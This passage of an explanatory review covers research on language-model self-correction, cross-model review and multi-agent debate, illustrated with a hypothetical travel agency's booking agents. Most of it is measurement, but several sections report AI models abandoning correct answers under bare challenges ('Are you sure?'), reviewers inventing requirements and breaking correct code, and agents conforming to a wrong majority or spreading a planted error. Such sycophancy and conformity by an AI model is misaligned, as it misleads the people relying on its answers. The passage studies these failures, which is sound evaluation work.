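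The models did notice some of their errors. On the mathematics task, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. That is not enough to raise accuracy if right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, or if the replacement is also wrong. To separate the two problems, the researchers told each model whether its answer was correct. Llama and Mistral then fixed only 17% of their wrong answers, although choosing randomly among the three remaining options would have fixed 33%. GPT-4o fixed 33%, Claude 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers, so this information helped the weaker models mainly by lowering their corruption rate.

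The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model can check a SAT solution against a list of conditions, but it can check a film rating only by making the same judgement again. The studies also used different models, and Tao's are mostly older. Answering again cannot by itself explain the SAT gains, because a fresh answer to the same prompt is on average no more accurate than the first. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, so the second pass must have added something, whether a check, a better prompt or more time on the problem.

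### Does revision need new information?

Tao and colleagues explain their results with the general principle that, without outside information, a model cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer by revising its own. This would hold for an ideal reasoner that had already drawn every conclusion from what it knew. Its draft would depend only on the question, its existing knowledge and chance, so it would learn nothing new from reading the draft.

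A language model has not drawn every conclusion that follows from its input. The charges in the booking record determine the total, so a model that gets the total wrong has all the information it needs but has done too little calculation, or done it badly. A second pass gives it more steps and a draft to test, which can take less work than finding a solution from nothing. DeepSeek's SAT result is a counterexample to the general rule that revision needs new information to help, since the model received no new facts about the problems. People in Tao's own study also improved with only the question and an earlier answer in front of them.

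The measurements do not test the principle directly either. Tao's group defines the gain from a revision as a quantity of information, which in theory can never be negative, but they calculate it from the change in the probability of the right answer or in the size of the error. The calculated gain can be negative, and it was on the film ratings. They acknowledge that this measure restates accuracy and error. The results therefore show that revision failed on these tasks, but do not establish that failure was inevitable.

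The principle is right about missing facts, such as an opening date that the booking model has never learned and no email mentions.

Huang and colleagues make a related argument that a model's first answer to a well-designed prompt should already be the best it can give, so asking for feedback can only distract it. This is more plausible for models that reason at length, because they can check their work before giving the first answer, and the more they check, the less a second pass can add. Gemini Pro improved by only one or two points on most of Stav's question sets.

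### The same computation spent on new samples

Even if extra computation helps, a critique may not be the best use of it. The usual alternative is to sample several answers and take the most common one, which researchers call self-consistency or majority voting. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate between copies of GPT-3.5. With nine responses each, voting solved 88.2% of school maths problems and debate solved 83.0%.

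Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, combined voting with self-critique. Their method samples eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of further reasoning, critique and correction, and then takes a vote. On a set of 500 competition maths problems, it beat a vote among eight unrefined solutions for all four models they tested. Accuracy rose from 29.4% to 58.0% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 79.0% to 81.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

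These comparisons match the number of solutions but not the computation. Refinement takes 104 model calls per problem and the vote takes 8. If eight samples take eight times as much computation as one, the paper's figures imply that refinement used roughly 6 to 34 times as much as voting, depending on the model. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give voting the same amount of computation. They argue that more samples would mostly repeat the same lines of reasoning, and found on one contest that 32 samples contained only about 2.5 distinct ones. But they grouped solutions by how similar their text was, and solutions with similar text can reach different answers.

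The critique itself contributed little. The rounds of reasoning and correction alone brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 55.6%, so the critique accounts for 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it accounts for 1.2 of the 2.6 points gained. Some of the smaller model's gain may come from having more chances to finish a solution in a readable form, which the study does not measure separately.

Many individual corrections did harm, and in some rounds they spoiled more answers than they fixed. The vote compensated for this, because a right answer still wins if it remains in most of the eight solutions. In a geometry problem that the paper presents as a success for critique, the solution already had the right answer, 28°. The critique then proposed the equation 124° + *x* + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle negative. The model did not use the equation and rebuilt its argument. It reached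 28° again, but with a mistake about which two angles of the triangle are equal. Another of the eight solutions was right for two rounds but became wrong in a later round.

The study shows that reworking solutions and then voting can beat a vote over a few solutions, but whether it beats a vote that uses the same amount of compute is still open. For problems like SAT, ordinary code can test each sampled solution and keep one that passes, which takes less compute than either method and needs no critique or vote.

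### Measuring the rates before relying on revision

An agency could measure both rates on records that people have already checked, and turn revision on only if the formula predicts a gain. Reitich tested this with the arithmetic problems. Rates estimated on two samples predicted the accuracy of a third to within 0.8 percentage points on average when the mix of difficulty was the same. When the new set contained problems of only one difficulty level, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. For Llama reading Mistral's solutions, the rates predicted a loss at every level. Leaving those answers alone kept accuracy at 84.9%, compared with 64.9% after revision. On ordinary school maths problems, which have no difficulty labels, features such as the number of sentences only weakly distinguished cases where revision helps from cases where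 it harms.

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) independently derived the same break-even rule and tested it on seven models. Models avoided losing accuracy only if their corruption rate was below about 0.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. A prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything cut its corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. (The loss must have built up over several rounds, since a 2% corruption rate cannot lower accuracy by more than 2 points in a single round.) Revising with this prompt brought almost no improvement because the prompt protected right answers without helping the model fix wrong ones.

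Correction and corruption rates get harder to measure as the baseline improves. At 95% accuracy, a reviser that spoils only 0.5% of the right records must fix 9.5% of the wrong ones to break even. A sample of 200 checked records would contain only about 10 wrong ones, so a single extra correction would move the estimated correction rate by 10 percentage points. The reviser would spoil about one of the other 190, and quite possibly none. The agency would need to check several thousand records to tell whether revision was helping.

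## Does a second model catch what the first one misses?

The travel agency could have its accounting agent review each booking record instead of asking the booking agent to check its own work. This changes up to three things at once. The accounting agent has not seen the conversation that led to the record, it may run on a different language model, and that model may be better or worse at finding errors.

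If the review then catches more errors, the agency needs to know which change was responsible. If the reviewer did better because it lacked the conversation history, it is enough to have the same model review the record in a new conversation (fresh-session review). If it did better because it was a different model, the agency needs cross-model review and probably a second supplier. If it did better because it was a more capable model, the agency could have that model write the records.

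### Two critics and their shared misses

A second critic is useful only for errors that the first one misses. Suppose a critic misses 40 of every 100 wrong records, like the one in the earlier example, and the agency adds another critic that also misses 40. If their misses are independent, the second critic misses 40% of the 40 records that got past the first, so 16 get past both. If they miss exactly the same records, all 40 get past both, and the agency has paid for a second review that catches nothing new.

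Real pairs of critics fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap. If two critics miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (rho), then

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The table applies this to 100 wrong records and a first critic that misses 40 of them.

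| Misses by second critic | Correlation of misses | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 16 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 28 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 70 | 0 | 28 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 18 |

A second critic can be useful because it misses different errors from the first or because it misses few errors overall. A poor critic that misses 70 errors independently of the first is as useful as one that misses only 40 but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. A good critic with the same correlation does almost as well as an average one with none. So when a pair of critics works well, the result alone does not show how much is due to the second critic's ability and how much to its difference from the first.

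A second critic also raises false alarms of its own. The critic in the example flagged 6 of 90 correct records, or 6.7%. If another critic independently flags correct records at the same rate and the agency acts on every objection, 12.9% of correct records get a false alarm.

### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another set, answered by 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models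 from different developers.

These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share an error, which may explain part of the trend among the best models. Still, when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, that model overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

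More recent models also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families (series of related models) decide whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

independent votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

A majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, and a third of the items came from those that people disagreed about most, so some of the shared answers that were marked wrong are reasonable minority readings.

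Even a panel worth only two or three independent votes can improve accuracy. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges checked product data for online shops. It was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it was more accurate than any of its members. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

Asking the same model again gives even less variety than asking a second model. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) collected five reviews of each item from the same model. All five agreed on 93% to 94% of items, and a majority vote was no more accurate than a single review. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

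Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations would have predicted about 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and because a computer program did the grading, an error in the answer key would count as a failure by every model. But if there are a few errors that no available model can catch, adding more critics will not help to catch them.

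Picking a critic from another model family is not enough either. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same claims as true or false, and used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated between families than within them (0.26 against 0.36), but both models accepted a similar share of false claims whether they came from different families (8.9%) or the same one (9.8%). With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an agency would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made the models.

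Such a test normally requires records that people have checked, but Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this requirement. They gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. On three collections of claims, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% was false. The method misses errors that both models make consistently. For example, if both have learned last year's opening date, they will accept it and reject the right one, so they won't contradict themselves.

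### The same model in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026, not the Song who led the sudoku study) tested whether removing the conversation history helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and five errors were then planted in each. The same model reviewed them either in the conversation that had produced them or in a new one that contained only the finished piece.

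Song first reported that fresh-session review clearly outperformed same-session review, with an F1 score of 28.6% against 24.5%. A later audit weakened this result by finding that, in one of the three runs of same-session review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they came from the model. Without that run, same-session review had an F1 score of 27.1%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Fresh-session review came first in only one of the three runs, and across all valid runs it found slightly fewer of the planted errors (27.1% against 28.3%).

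A fresh-session review did better than asking for a second review in the original conversation, which scored 21.7%. This was the one result that survived the audit. The program that matched findings to planted errors may have scored the fresh sessions too low, because it compared the words in the reviews with Korean descriptions, and 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English.

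The small effect is surprising next to the Self-Correction Bench results, where models corrected far more errors when Tsui moved the errors from their own answers into the user's message. One likely reason for the difference is that Song asked models to look for errors in their own answers, while Tsui did not. Song's request may have worked the same way as adding "Wait".

Clearing the history also does not change what the model learned in training. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six open models answered questions about medical images, then judged wrong answers from all six. Each judgement took place in a fresh session, and the prompt did not reveal which model had written the answer. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how hard each error was to spot, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high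 when the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of the other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

Hiding the wrong answer was not enough either, because the model gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time when it answered the question again. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check, in which they asked a fresh session about the one visual detail that would decide between the original answer and a rival one. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones. The models were small, and a misread image may be harder to correct than a misread email.

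Starting a fresh session can also discard useful information. In *A-ProS* (2026), models revised programs up to three times after feedback on failed submissions. One pair of models solved 40.4% of the problems when it kept the conversation, which included the failed attempts, and 29.8% when the system cleared the conversation before each revision. In the booking example, the history contains last week's email about the aisle seat. The agency should therefore give a fresh reviewer the customer's emails but not the booking agent's reasoning.

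Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, also tested a second round of review. After a fresh-session review, the reviewer wrote questions, another session answered them, and a new reviewer checked the piece again with the questions and answers available. Over the two rounds, false alarms rose by 62%, from 5.2 to 8.5 per piece, while planted errors found rose only from 2.6 to 3.0 out of 5. Recall rose from 53% to 61%, although Song states in a later paper that the extra round did not improve it.

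F1 still fell from 37.6% to 30.3%. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which counted a repeated finding against the reviewer even when it was correct. Leaving out the repeats, precision fell from about 34% to 26%. Some of the false alarms may also have been real defects that nobody had planted. (The scores are higher than in the earlier study because Song had improved the matching program.)

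### A different model: Song's 900 sessions

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) used the same 30 pieces and 150 planted errors, but added reviews by models from other developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 900 review sessions, the audit removed the 30 from the doubtful run and 14 in which the call to the model had failed, leaving 856.

Single reviews had similar F1 scores. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 32.3%, but its lead over a fresh Claude session, at 28.6%, could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% to 27.0%, no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original conversation.

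Pairs of reviews gave clearer results. The table shows how many planted errors at least one of the reviews found. The reviewers saw only the finished pieces. Each review covers all 30 pieces, except in the last row, which leaves out one because a session failed.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
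| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude reviews did, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. But a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two by Claude, which suggests that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer here. Using GPT-5.4 for both reviews would have gained about 10 of the 14 points, and the mixed pair's remaining lead of about 4 points could be chance. The experiment therefore shows that adding GPT-5.4 helped, but not how much of the improvement came from using two different models.

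The 14-point gap is also the most favourable one. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends heavily on which runs go into a pair. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed the same 65 of the 150 errors. With the same individual miss rates, they would have shared about 54 misses if their misses were independent. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.31. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of errors found by at least one model from 56.7% to only 58.0%.

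The models' ranking depended on the material, which is the best evidence that they differ in more than overall ability. On code, Claude's fresh-session reviews had an F1 of 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 40.7% and Claude 24.5%. Song did not test these differences statistically, and each category has only ten pieces.

The matching program could also credit a finding that named the right line but described a different problem, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Song repeated the comparison on the published verdicts from ReaLMistake, with Claude 3 Opus as the outside reviewer. The mixed pair found 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the original model, a difference that could be due to chance.

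A different model has false beliefs of its own. By a rough keyword count, 9% of the false alarms from outside reviewers came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. Similarly, a reviewer with older training data might wrongly object that an airline does not fly to Vienna if the route opened last month.

### Similar models and harder errors

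A larger comparison also favours using a different model as the checker, though the models' ability complicates this result too. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Like the sudoku study, it measured the gain from keeping only the answers that a checker accepts. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

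Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check themselves while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But a strong model's own answers are also mostly right, so there is less to gain from filtering them than from filtering answers from other model families, which include much weaker models.

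Strong models' errors are also harder to find. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's solutions to very hard maths problems, and all three found errors more easily in Claude's solutions than in those of the two stronger models. Gemini and GPT-5 both did worst on Gemini's solutions, so leniency towards its own work may not explain Gemini's result. Claude was far from reliable at finding the stronger models' errors, even though it was checking another model's work.

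### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other's programs

A reviewer that also rewrites the output has to fix errors as well as find them. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 medium and hard programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex). Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer read the problem and the draft but could not run code, and it returned either a revised program or the unchanged draft. Hidden tests determined whether each program was correct.

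Claude's first drafts passed on 106 problems and GPT-5.5's passed on 83. The correction and corruption rates are calculated from the number of programs each review fixed or broke.

| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before and after (%) | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6 / 89.7 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6 / 84.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) |
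| Claude | Claude | 91.4 / 91.4 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (2.8%) |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4 / 82.8 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12.3%) |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 correct ones, and there were only 10 wrong ones to fix. Even if it had fixed all 10, the pass rate would have fallen from 91.4% to 88.8%. Claude's drafts contained 10.6 correct programs for every wrong one, and GPT-5.5 broke 12.3% of the correct ones, so the break-even condition would have required an impossible correction rate of 130% (12.3% × 10.6).

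When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts instead, it needed to fix only 15% of the wrong programs to break even, and it fixed 79%. Its review produced a net gain of 21 correct programs, but GPT-5.5 gained 15 by reviewing its own drafts, so most of the improvement didn't require a different model.

Some of the 26 fixes did not correct semantic errors. In one case that Xiang and colleagues describe, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading a correct solution. They do not report how many of the fixes were of this kind. An automatic check could have caught such an error with less computation.

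Each model broke a larger share of the other's correct programs than of its own. This could be chance, since the numbers are small, but it fits a result from *Hard2Verify*, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to accept a correct solution if they had written it themselves. A model that is lenient towards its own work lets errors through, but it is also less likely to break correct programs.

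The damage often came from unnecessary rewriting. For one problem, Claude had written a working solution that kept a list of numbers in order, and GPT-5.5 replaced it with a different data structure that failed the tests. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it included instructions to look for bugs and inefficiencies and to always return a final program. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the reviewer first decide whether to change anything.

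That decision depends on how often the reviewer objects to correct work, which varies greatly between models. Mahmud had 12 models review 114 faulty and 114 correct pieces of code for computer chips. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty pieces, but their false alarm rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Reviewers misapplied rules of the programming language or invented requirements that weren't in the specification. In the study of mathematical proofs, by contrast, weaker critics mainly missed more errors. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms, when it was made to trace the code step by step and give its reasons before its verdict.

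Xiang and colleagues tested only one pair of models on short, self-contained programs, and newer versions of both have since come out. For this pair, the best arrangement was Claude without a reviewer, which passed 91.4% of the problems at about $0.23 each. GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer passed 89.7% at about $0.44 each.

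## Do repeated exchanges between agents correct errors or reinforce them?

In the reviews described so far, criticism went in one direction and usually stopped after a round or two. In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, often repeatedly. If one of three agents puts last year's date in a booking record, the other two can correct it, but the exchange can also lead an agent with the right date to abandon it.

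Most later studies build on a procedure from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

1. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the others' answers and reasoning, with a prompt to use them as additional advice.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat.
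4. The most common final answer becomes the team's answer.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly answered 595 gems, and the other answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent fixed the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After another exchange, it also reached 595.

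Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 69.0% for a vote without any exchange. On school maths problems, the figures were 85.0%, 77.0% and 81.0%. Debate's lead over the vote is unlikely to be due to chance in arithmetic but could be in school maths. In some debates, the agents reached the right answer although all of them had started with a wrong one, which a vote cannot do. In others, they settled on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

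### What does the exchange add to a vote?

In that comparison, the vote used three answers and the debate used at least six, so the extra answers may explain part of the gain. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several forms of debate with a simple vote over the first answers of five identical agents. Across seven tests, the vote averaged 76.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The best of nine debate set-ups averaged 73.8% and 69.9%, even though two rounds of debate used 15 answers per question and the vote used 5.

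Qwen's gap comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99.0% and the debate set-up that did best overall scored 76.0%. On the other six tests, their averages are within 0.2 percentage points of each other. With Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead even without arithmetic.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on four models and nine benchmarks, with about six model calls per question, in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*). No method beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of its 36 comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini, a vote also beat Du's method on six of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible.

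This comparison was somewhat unfair to debate because the prompts for the single answers and the votes told the model to think step by step, while those in Du's method did not. On a test of general knowledge, that instruction alone raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 65.3% to 80.7%.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models. For each model, they compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers, so both methods used nine answers. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

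| Test | One answer | Vote over nine answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 |
| School maths | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 |

Everyday knowledge is the only area where the gap between voting and debate is unlikely to be due to chance. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the agents had to reread each other's answers in every round.

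The exchange corrected errors. In ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after the first, then stayed level for the remaining rounds. But using the same number of calls to generate independent answers improved accuracy about as much.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Long transcripts had exceeded the models' input limits without any warning, and until they fixed this, debate appeared to score 1.8 points lower than the vote.

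Some of the benefit of debate may come from asking models to reconsider their answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam questions. Where the copies disagreed, each one reconsidered its answer alone and, in a separate run, after reading the others' answers and reasoning. A vote was right 76.2% of the time on the first answers and 77.35% of the time after reconsideration in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the other answers corrected 107 of the group's answers, made 107 wrong and took 57% more tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly reports that debate only slightly beat voting on average and that many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

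### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's count, and adds one to the count each time it reads that answer.

Suppose each of several agents has a total count of 10, of which 6 are for the right answer, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. An agent that reads three answers can expect 1.8 of them to be right. Its expected belief in the right answer afterwards is

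(6 + 1.8) ÷ (10 + 3) = 60%

In a single debate, the belief could rise to 69% if all three answers are right or fall to 46% if all three are wrong, but averaged over many debates it stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The expected share of correct agents therefore stays the same, however many rounds the debate lasts.

The result holds if each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. The model also assumes, though defenders of debate dispute this, that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them, so a sound argument is no more persuasive than a faulty one.

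Discussion can make the final vote less accurate even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same. For example, if three agents each have a 60% chance of answering a two-choice question correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If discussion brings all three to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

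The average agent's accuracy did stay roughly level in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, but the arithmetic results do not fit the theory well. A single Qwen agent solved 81.4% of the arithmetic problems, while a team solved only 67.0% after three rounds of debate. That drop is too large for a neutral exchange to explain.

Other results suggest that right answers are somewhat more persuasive than wrong ones. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), copies of Qwen3-8B debated questions from four tests. Agents in a wrong minority switched to a correct majority in 65% to 79% of cases, while agents in a correct minority switched to a wrong majority in 23% to 51%. Hao's group also found that GPT-4o adopted correct answers more readily than wrong ones, even after adjusting for how many agents had given each answer. The agents were therefore not just following the majority, although the advantage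 of right answers was too small to improve the group's vote in Hao's experiment.

### Three agents and a false consensus

Suppose two of the travel agency's three agents have learned last year's opening date and write 18 March as the customer's departure date. The third has the current opening date and writes 11 March. A vote at this point would pick the wrong date by two to one, but the split is a sign of a possible error, and the agency could send the record to a clerk.

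If the agents discuss the record before voting, the third agent is outnumbered. The other two give matching dates and similar reasons, which look like independent confirmation but come from the same false belief. If the third agent defers, the vote for 18 March becomes unanimous, so no clerk sees the record.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 records, all three agents are right on 900 and make the same error on 20. Only one agent is wrong on 40 records, and only one is right on the other 40. The table shows what happens if agents in the minority always defer to the majority.

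| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Right by majority vote | 940 | 940 |
| Split votes | 80 | 0 |
| Unanimous but wrong | 20 | 60 |
| Right after a clerk settles the splits | 980 | 940 |

About 2% of the unanimous records are wrong before discussion, and 6% are wrong afterwards. Comparing accuracy by vote alone would show no difference between the two stages.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls agreement on a wrong conclusion "false consensus" and attributes it to agents making the same errors because they share a model, and to agents conforming to the others. In the example, shared errors create the wrong majority, and conformity removes the dissent.

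Real agents defer less reliably than the ones in the table, but a lone correct agent still has little influence. Hao's group gave GPT-4o the answers of four other agents and varied how many were right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct answers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Many systems end a debate as soon as all agents agree. On a set of engineering questions in *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents agreed after an average of 1.8 rounds, and 17.4% of the agreed answers were wrong. The paper proposes a statistical rule that accepts an answer only if no other answer remains plausible. The rule accepts answers to fewer questions, but a larger share of those answers is correct.

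An agent may also change its answer without losing the knowledge behind its first one. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted agents unanimously asserted a wrong answer to a two-step reasoning question. The model's internal activity showed that agents that gave in still represented their original premise. If this holds more widely, counting the agents that changed their answer will overstate how many were persuaded.

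### Answer switching without an argument

Models sometimes abandon a right answer when challenged, even if the challenger gives no reason. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions from seven tests, then challenged each answer with a short remark. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

The wording of the challenge had a large effect. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because most of its answers had been right.

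More recent models differ widely. *Certainty robustness* (2026) repeated the "Are you sure?" challenge with 200 questions. GPT-5.2 went from 133 right answers to 67, changing 72 right answers to wrong ones and fixing 6 wrong ones. That is a corruption rate of 54% and a correction rate of 9%, and at those rates accuracy would fall from any baseline above about 14%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132, with 9 answers spoiled and 10 fixed. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest initial score, 169, and the most stable answers. All three models have since had successors.

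A model that resists "Are you sure?" may still give in to an agent that states a different answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with 11 frontier models. The models' ranking by how often they switched after a bare challenge was almost unrelated to their ranking after someone asserted the opposite answer. They also switched for different reasons. One model corrected itself by working out the answer again, while another abandoned correct answers without any written working. An agency would therefore have to test its agents with the kind of disagreement they will meet in a debate.

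Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied agents switching answers during debates. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and gave each team three tests. In 21 of the 30 cases, accuracy was lower after two rounds of debate than with a vote on the first answers. The largest drop, from 40.0% to 28.0%, occurred when one Llama agent and two Mistral agents debated academic questions.

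Agents switched from correct to incorrect answers more often than the reverse, and were most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Promising the agents a payoff for correct answers and telling them to maximise it did not reduce these harmful switches.

Ferreira's teams, by contrast, corrected more answers than they made wrong. One likely reason is that many of their models were newer and more accurate, so an agent that changed its answer to match the others was right more often.

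### One error in a team of agents

When agents divide up a task, an error can spread without a vote. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams by planting a single error and tracking how many agents adopted it. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a reviewer. In chains of agents, the error spread from one agent to the next.

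*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim who led the study of correlated errors) reports the most widely quoted figures on this question. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with tasks that included financial analysis, web research and software repair. Relative to a single agent, which counts as 1, "error amplification" was 17.2 for agents that worked separately, 7.8 for agents that debated as peers, and 4.4 for agents whose work a coordinating agent checked.

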